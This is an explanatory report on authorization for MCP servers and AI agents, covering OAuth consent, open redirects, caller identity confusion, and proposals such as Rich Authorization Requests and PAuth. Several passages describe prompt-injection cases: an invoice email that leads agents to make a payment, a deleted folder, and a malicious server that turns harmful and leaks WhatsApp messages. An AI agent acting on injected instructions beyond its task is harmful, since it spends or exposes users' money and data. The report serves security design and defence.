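Members of the IETF's OAuth mailing list debated a related problem in December 2025. In *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, Parad (2025) argued that open registration turns a login server into an open redirector, a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address. Phishers value such sites because links to them look genuine. Parad saw this as abuse that deserved attention, though not strictly a security flaw.

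Aaron Parecki replied that the IETF's 2025 security guidance already covers the problem. Under that guidance, a server should redirect people automatically only to addresses it trusts. Otherwise, it may inform users and rely on them "to make the correct decision". Parecki saw a big difference between redirecting people automatically and redirecting them after a click, so he thought a server shouldn't send anyone to an untrusted address without a click, even to report an error. Parad agreed that a click greatly reduces the harm, but doubted that many providers were thinking about this.

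MCP's maintainers have run into the same problem when registrations expire. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a server can't notify a client that its identifier is no longer valid without creating an open redirect.

Parad was concerned about where the browser goes. In the attack Zhou and colleagues describe, an authorization code goes there too, and whoever receives it can take over the victim's access. The main safeguard is the user's decision on the consent page. Open registration involves accepting any redirect URI, so it is reasonably safe only if the consent page shows where the code will go.

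Many deployed MCP servers don't protect users' consent. Of the 119 servers, 114 accepted any redirect URI and 72 didn't display it, so at least 67 did both. This combination is more worrying than accepting any URI alone, because a stranger could choose where the user is redirected and the user couldn't see the destination.

Showing the address would help only users who read it and recognize a wrong one. Several proposals therefore rely less on the user:

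- Zhou and colleagues recommend a list of permitted redirect URI patterns. This blocks most strangers' addresses, but also honest new clients that don't fit the list.
- hi120ki, in *Weaponize the MCP*, suggests limiting self-registered clients to an approved list of scopes, which would exclude powers such as transferring money or changing passwords unless MCP needs them.
- Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, favours Client ID Metadata Documents, so that the server judges the client's domain.

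The July 2026 specification also tightened registration checks. In an example from Duende Software (2026), a server rejects an unencrypted redirect URI from an installed application unless the URI points to the user's own computer. Under that rule, a stranger can still register an ordinary encrypted web address as the redirect URI.

### One approval, many callers

A server can also misuse consent after login. Suppose a user connects an assistant to an MCP server for Slack, the workplace messaging service. The MCP server logs in to Slack once and keeps the credentials. If it never checks who is calling, any other program that can reach it can read and post messages under the same approval, and those requests will look legitimate to Slack.

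*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. One approval covers every caller, as in the proxy attack, but here the attacker doesn't need the user to click a link.

The researchers analysed the code of 6,137 open-source MCP server projects, mostly by automated means, and judged 2,846 of them (46.4%) insecure. Their breakdown has three patterns:

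- In 1,279 projects, tools ran without any authorization check.
- In 242, the server authorized once, stored the result and reused it for later calls.
- In 1,639, the server made checks while running, but they relied on shared memory or covered only part of what was needed.

These figures add up to more than 2,846, probably because some projects contain more than one pattern. Stored approval fits the study's title best, but it is the least common pattern, so the 46.4% shouldn't be read as the share of servers that reuse a user's consent. The breakdown lists only 2,554 projects as secure, which leaves 737 that are neither in that group nor among the 2,846.

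The study measured published code, so it can't show how many people are exposed. Some of these servers may run only on a user's own computer, where outsiders can't reach them, while others may run in thousands of places. Even among projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, the researchers classed only about a third as secure. In a separate check of 87 popular MCP projects, they found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

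Huang and colleagues blame the servers' developers for this problem, since the specification allows stored approvals but sets no rules for limiting them. They propose that a server create a separate session when a client first connects, and tie the token and the caller's identity to that session. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* that the newest version of MCP removed both the opening exchange and the session identifier, so this remedy no longer fits. Servers that follow the new version have to check the caller's token on every request instead.

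### Servers that change after approval

The US National Security Agency wrote in its May 2026 advice for organizations that use MCP, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that the protocol spread faster than its security model developed. The agency points out that authorization is optional and that MCP sets no rules of its own for refreshing, revoking or reusing tokens. It adds that many implementations have no login, and that those with one often don't distinguish permission to read data from permission to change or delete it.

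The NSA gives no figures, but its point about missing logins is consistent with the survey. The July 2026 specification has since added some rules on refresh tokens.

The agency's most useful warning is that a server users already trust can often gain new abilities or reach new data without asking them again. In one demonstration, researchers built a malicious MCP server that showed harmless instructions when the user installed it and switched to harmful ones after its second use. It then led the user's AI application to reveal messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

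*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that half of the servers with several versions in an MCP registry had changed their advertised description, software packages or address. It also reports that 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves may be innocent, since companies often change hosting providers.

OAuth's audience rule offers some protection when a server moves, because a token for the old address shouldn't work at the new one. But if a server stays at the same address and changes what its tools do, the existing token remains valid and the user sees no new consent screen.

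The NSA advises organizations to prefer local servers for private data, restrict what each tool can reach, and record every call along with the identities involved. It also recommends scanning company networks for MCP servers that have no login. The advice is sensible for organizations with security staff, but someone connecting a personal calendar can follow little of it.

### Later counts

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This figure can't be compared with the earlier survey to show a sharp decline, because the tests largely left out servers that demanded a login. It also counts servers protected by fixed keys as lacking OAuth. In the largest of Padilla's four scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential.

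Many of these servers were short-lived. Of the 464, 193 had disappeared three days later, which suggests that a good number were experiments.

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly servers adopted the July specification. They picked 1,000 entries at random from the official MCP registry and contacted the servers in October and November 2026. In November, responses from 549 servers showed which versions they supported, and 400 of those servers (72.9%) responded only in a version older than July's. Seventeen still used the first version, which had no authorization rules.

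These results measure protocol versions in general, and a server on an older version may still handle OAuth well. The researchers also didn't log in, so they couldn't identify the version used by 275 servers that asked for credentials, which is where OAuth matters most.

### Why deployments lag

Four versions of MCP's authorization rules came out between March 2025 and July 2026. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers built only enough for clients to connect. The missing checks are easy to overlook because genuine logins still work on a server that accepts the wrong redirect URI or an authorization code that has already been used, so users have nothing to report.

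Padilla blames the default settings of developer tools. The quickest way to set up a server still produces one without a login, a default left over from when MCP ran on single computers. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis once had similar defaults, and many operators had to secure their systems afterwards.

Operators also have little reason to upgrade quickly, because old versions keep working and MCP has set no date for retiring them. Wang and colleagues advise clients that need to reach many servers to keep supporting the older protocol, which makes sense for each client but removes some of the pressure on servers to upgrade. Of 422 servers that supported only older versions in October and could still be checked in November, 27 had added the new one. Sixteen of those were under the same domain, so a single operator may account for most of the change.

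Of the 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 also connected users to an outside service. These were harder to run because their operators had to handle two OAuth exchanges correctly and keep them linked, although another company often controlled one of the exchanges.

Hosting platforms could fix some of this for many developers at once. In Sohail's small sample from June 2025, 53 of the 56 servers hosted on the platform Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery handles logins centrally, which probably explains much of the difference, though more careful developers may also have chosen it. However, a flaw in the consent page of a shared login system could affect every server that relies on that system.

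## What can a scope not say about an agent's task?

A scope can name a kind of action, such as making payments, but it can't describe the one payment a user has in mind. Suppose that someone asks an AI agent to pay this month's electricity bill. The bill comes to €84.20, and the supplier is a company called Northgate Energy. The user's bank offers a scope named payments.create, the agent's client requests it, and the user clicks "Allow":

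| | What the user wants | What the scope permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payee | Northgate Energy | Anyone the user could pay |
| Amount | €84.20 | Any amount within the bank's own limits |
| Number of payments | One | Any number until access ends |
| Purpose | Settling this month's bill | Anything |

The payment takes seconds, but the access token may last an hour and the refresh token may last months.

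*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the mismatch by distinguishing an operator from an operation. The operator is the tool that makes payments, and the operation is that tool together with a particular payee and amount. A scope covers only the operator, and offering more scopes wouldn't solve the problem. If a bank sorted payments into 100 bands by size, a customer with 50 payees would need 5,000 scopes to cover every combination, and each scope would still allow a range of amounts instead of an exact one. Some amounts also aren't known when the user consents. For example, an agent asked to pay a quarter of a credit card balance has to look up the balance first.

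A spending limit reduces the possible damage, but it doesn't specify what the user asked for either. Under a €500 limit, an agent could pay a stranger €499 even though the user agreed only to pay Northgate €84.20.

### From fixed code to choices at run time

A conventional bill-paying program with the payments.create scope could empty the account too, but its developer decided in advance when it pays and how it calculates the amount. An agent makes these decisions while it works, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that it bases them on text that mixes instructions with whatever it has read along the way.

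This is why prompt injection could cause a folder to be deleted with a valid token in the file server example. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the condition that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

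The agents are again confused deputies, using the user's authority to follow instructions in a stranger's email. The electricity bill carries the same risk, because the agent has to read it to pay it. An agent can also make mistakes without an attacker, such as misplacing a decimal point or making the same payment twice.

Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that used the right tool with the wrong amount or payee, and every call satisfied the scope. This follows from the definition of a scope, so the simulation illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

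### Two checks that look alike

Many AI applications show a prompt of their own before they call a tool, with choices such as "allow once" and "always allow". It can look much like an OAuth consent screen, but a different party enforces it and it stops different things:

| | OAuth grant | Tool-call prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who enforces it | The bank, on every request | The AI application, before it sends a request |
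| What the user decides | Which scopes the client gets | Whether this call may run, or this tool from now on |
| What it can stop | Any action outside the scope, even if the application is compromised | A wrong payment within the scope, if the user notices it |
| What it can't stop | A wrong payment within the scope | A thief who takes a stolen token straight to the bank |

Surapani and colleagues describe the trade-off behind this table. A check placed closer to the data and further from the model is harder to bypass, but it has less information about the task and why the request was made.

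Choosing "always allow" creates a second standing permission, which the AI application stores. Clearing that setting doesn't revoke the token at the bank, and if the user revokes the token, the setting may remain and apply again when they next connect the account. Step-up authorization doesn't add a check on these payments, because it starts only when a token lacks a required scope, and this token already covers payments.

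The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation. It doesn't require either, and it leaves the design of the confirmation prompt to each application.

People tire of frequent permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users eventually stop paying close attention to these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approve 97% of them. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

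Better evidence comes from a test by Anthropic that Hyrax describes on its blog. People reviewing commands caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89%. Anthropic used these results to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts, and people may check a bank transfer more carefully than a line of code. Even so, the steep decline suggests that a prompt before every call gives weak protection.

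According to the same post, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of the plan rejections are probably requests for a different approach rather than safety objections, but people seem to read a plan more carefully than they read repeated requests to run commands.

Surapani and colleagues criticize prompts that display only "Allow this action?" and recommend showing the exact operation, the sources that influenced it and alternatives, such as editing the details. For the electricity bill, a useful prompt would show €84.20, Northgate's account number and the email the agent took them from.

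### Writing the bill into the request

OAuth already has a way to ask for something more specific than a scope. With Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that the IETF published as RFC 9396, a client sends a structured description of the access it wants. Adapted from the payment example by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, the request for the electricity bill might contain:

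```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "84.20"
  },
  "creditorName": "Northgate Energy",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "…"}
}
```

The authorization server shows these details on the consent screen and attaches them to the token. If the agent tries to pay €842 or to pay someone else, the bank's payment service can refuse. These details fill in the first two rows of the table at the start of this section, the payee and the amount.

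Nothing in the example limits the number of payments, so the bank would have to define this type of request as covering a single payment, or add a field for a count, and then keep track. The request still could not capture the payment's purpose. If a forged bill gave a criminal's account number, the agent would copy that number into the request and the consent screen would display it accurately. Only a user who knew Northgate's real account number, or a bank that compared the account with the name, would catch the error.

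The extension provides a common container, but each service still has to define its own types, decide how to display them and program its resource servers to enforce them. An authorization server must reject any type it doesn't recognize. There is also no standard way to tell which of two requests gives more access, because that depends on how each service defines its fields.

RFC 9396 also gives an agent no way to find out how to build a valid request for a service it is using for the first time. The IETF's draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would have services publish machine-readable descriptions of their authorization details types. A service could also answer an inadequate request with an error containing the details it needs, which the client could copy into its next request. This would work much like MCP's step-up authorization, except that the error would specify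 details such as a payee and an amount instead of a scope.

Sharma and colleagues object that every value has to be known when the user consents. That isn't a problem for one bill with a printed total, but in a task with several steps that depend on earlier ones, the agent would have to ask for approval again each time it learned a new value, and the user would be back to confirming every step.

### Checking each call against the task

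PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, treats the user's request as permission for exactly the calls needed to carry it out. Suppose that Northgate runs an MCP server that reports what each customer owes, and the user asks the agent to pay that amount from their bank account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the agent can't change it, and both servers receive a copy.
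2. The bank's own language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then works out from the program which payment the bank should expect. The researchers call this description a slice.
3. The agent asks Northgate's server for the amount due. The server returns €84.20 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and the call that produced it.
4. The agent asks the bank to pay and attaches the envelope. The bank checks Northgate's signature, calculates the expected amount and compares it with the request.

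Simplified, the bank's slice is:

Bank.pay(user, Northgate, Northgate.amount_due(user))

The slice defines the amount as a calculation, so the user doesn't need to know the figure in advance. If injected text leads the agent to request a payment of €184.20 or name a different payee, the request won't match the slice, and the bank will ask the user about that specific payment. The model that translates the task doesn't read the user's emails or web pages, where injected instructions usually appear.

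Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing a payee, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition such as a budget limit:

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Improper calls stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten to include every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
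| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" means PAuth asked the user for permission, so a careless user could still approve a wrong payment. The tests used invented accounts, and the researchers wrote the improper calls themselves.

The original wording is closer to how people talk. In one of the 29 tasks that needed a prompt, the user asked the agent to update next month's rent payment without giving the new amount. However, most of the original tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for studying prompt injection, and some were designed to make the agent get its instructions from a file. Everyday requests might therefore need fewer prompts, or more if people are vaguer.

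Much also depends on Northgate's cooperation. Many bills arrive as email attachments, and the bank can't verify a number that a model has read from a document, so it would have to ask the user. Alternatively, the agent could read the bill first and rewrite the task with the amount and account highlighted for the user to confirm. Either way, catching a forged bill again depends on a person looking at the account number.

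PAuth also reduces privacy, because each server receives the full text of the task. Someone who asks an agent to pay a clinic and then email a relative about the treatment would reveal both requests to the bank. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a server can't check a call against a task it hasn't received. Translating a task costs between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, but every participating server has to pay for its own translation.

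### Recording who acts for whom

When a payment goes wrong, the bank needs to establish whether the customer or an agent made it. An ordinary OAuth token identifies the user and the client, but it may not show whether a person was pressing the buttons. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose recording the two separately, with three linked tokens:

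- The user's ID token, which already exists in OpenID Connect, identifies the customer.
- An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and can set out what the agent may do and for how long.

The bank could then apply lower limits to agents than to people, or cut off one agent without affecting the customer's other software. Identity alone wouldn't prevent an injected payment, but it would leave an accurate record of which agent made it, which would help in a dispute.

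Someone still has to write the limits in the delegation token. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce by itself, so they suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews. In their example, a user gives an agent access to a project's folders but not to the financial ones, and the model produces a rule that blocks a folder named "financials2023". If another folder named "budget" also held financial records, the user would have to notice that the rule didn't block it.

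They recommend basing these rules on resources, because a service can list its folders and accounts but can't list every task. For the electricity bill, such a rule might confine the agent to one bank account and a few approved payees. This would prevent a payment to a stranger but not a second payment to Northgate.

### Passing on part of the job

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, as in the invoice example. Several proposals require each agent to pass on no more authority than it has. If A is the set of permitted actions, the rule is:

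A_user ⊇ A_assistant ⊇ A_finance agent

The assistant might have permission to read invoices and to pay Northgate up to €84.20, and would give the finance agent only the permission to pay. In the invoice example, the first agent's task was only to read, so it would have had no payment permission to pass on. The payment service could have refused the payment if it checked the whole chain of delegation.

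*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how such a check could work. Each agent signs the token it passes on. The service checks every token from the last back to the original, confirming that the signature is genuine, that the token gives no more access than the one before it, and that nobody has revoked it. It repeats the full check each time.

OAuth's token exchange covers part of this. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, the standard lets a token list each party that has acted. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different kind of token, therefore overstates the problem when it claims that an exchanged token keeps no record of the original chain. However, the standard does not require each step to narrow the access.

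Even narrower tokens can together allow more than the task requires. If the assistant gives two finance agents permission to pay €84.20 each, both can stay within their limits and together pay €168.40. To prevent this, the bank or some other service has to keep a running total for the whole task. *Bounded Agents* takes this approach by recording what has already happened and using that record to reject forbidden combinations of actions.

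### When the employer decides

In a company, the person who gives an agent permission may not be the person it works for. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that became stable in June 2026, lets an organization's policy replace the employee's consent. An administrator decides which groups of employees may use which MCP servers, and records this with the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins.

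When an employee logs in, the identity provider gives the AI application a short-lived signed statement. According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the statement confirms that the employee may reach a particular MCP server through that application. The application exchanges the statement for an access token from the MCP server's own authorization server, and the employee never sees a consent screen for that server. This works only if the authorization server already trusts the company's identity provider for logins, as Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) specify in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*.

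If 2,000 employees each use ten servers, individual consent takes 20,000 approvals, whereas an administrator approving the servers centrally makes ten decisions. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) lists other benefits, including a single record of who has access and less risk that someone connects a personal account to a work tool. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* adds that companies can shorten the life of access tokens, since renewing them doesn't interrupt anyone. An employee who leaves then loses access quickly.

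Security teams therefore gain control, as do identity providers such as Okta, which was the first to support the extension. Employees gain convenience but no longer decide whether an AI application should connect to their work accounts. Posta, Pathan and Kobler argue in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* that in a company "asking each user to consent is the wrong model". They work for Okta and solo.io, whose software supports the extension, but their argument is reasonable because the data usually belongs to the employer. Model Context Protocol's documentation still describes individual consent as ideal for consumers.

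The extension moves the decision without making it more specific. According to the company Archestra's blog, the signed statement contains the user, the client, the server and the permitted scopes. An accounts clerk's agent could therefore receive payments.create at the clerk's first login, with no payee or amount specified. Employees may also end up with connections they never use, each of which increases what a successful prompt injection can reach. As with Microsoft's administrator consent, one careless approval can affect everyone in a group.

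### Extending OAuth or replacing its model

South and colleagues want to build on OAuth because it is already supported almost everywhere and has tested ways to renew and revoke access. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) takes the same approach, adding agent identities and delegation chains to OpenID Connect. Even *AIP* describes OAuth as the better choice when a person logs in to a service within a single organization.

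Others think the underlying model is wrong for agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, say OAuth handles a single delegation well, but argue that identity systems for agents need a new design because the existing ones assume a human user. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while an agent can come up with actions nobody listed. They would treat delegation as a contract whose conditions a service checks at the moment of use.

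The electricity bill example supports the first group, since a Rich Authorization Request can specify both the payee and the amount. The critics have a stronger case for tasks with several steps. In the PAuth tests, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls, and 26 needed at least five. But the critics' designs also keep much of the existing systems. PAuth is added to MCP servers, and for less sensitive websites its designers suggest a proxy that turns approved calls into ordinary OAuth requests. Ibrahim and Li add their conditions to an organization's existing access rules. The two sides disagree more about what should check a call after OAuth has connected the account than about whether to keep OAuth.

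Each remedy has costs, which fall on different people:

| Remedy | Prompts for the user | What the bank has to add | Where a mistake can enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich Authorization Requests | One for each payment | A payment type and code to enforce it | The agent copies details from a false bill |
| PAuth | None if the task is complete and the call matches it | A language model and signature checks | The model misreads the task |
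| Authenticated delegation | A review of the limits | Support for two new tokens | The model writes the wrong limits |
| Narrowing chains | None after the first approval | Checks on every link | An agent passes on too much |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | None | Trust in the employer's identity provider | An administrator approves too much |

If each payment needed a separate request, someone who pays ten bills a month would see 120 consent screens a year. A bank could reduce this by letting users approve a regular payee up to a monthly maximum. If the limit for Northgate, the user's electricity supplier, were €120 a month, the most an agent could misspend there in a year would be €1,440, all of it paid to that supplier. Like payments.create, this is a standing permission, but it is much safer.

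Detailed permissions will probably reach payments long before they reach most other services. Banks have good reasons to adopt new formats, since they handle large sums and already need to show customers the details of a payment. The operator of a small note-taking server has much less to gain, and many MCP servers still used only older versions of the protocol months after the July 2026 release.

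Errors in translation are harder to assess. Sharma and colleagues argue that when the bank's model misreads a task, it usually causes an unnecessary prompt, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match a wrong payment by chance. This holds if the two errors are independent, but the bank's model and the agent read the same sentence and may misread it in the same way. "Pay the last bill" could mean the most recent bill or the only one still unpaid. If both models choose the wrong meaning, the payment matches the rule and goes through. Sharma and colleagues mention one remedy, which is for the agent to restate the task before it starts. This adds a prompt, but the prompt shows the user a whole plan, and Claude Code's users seem to read plans.
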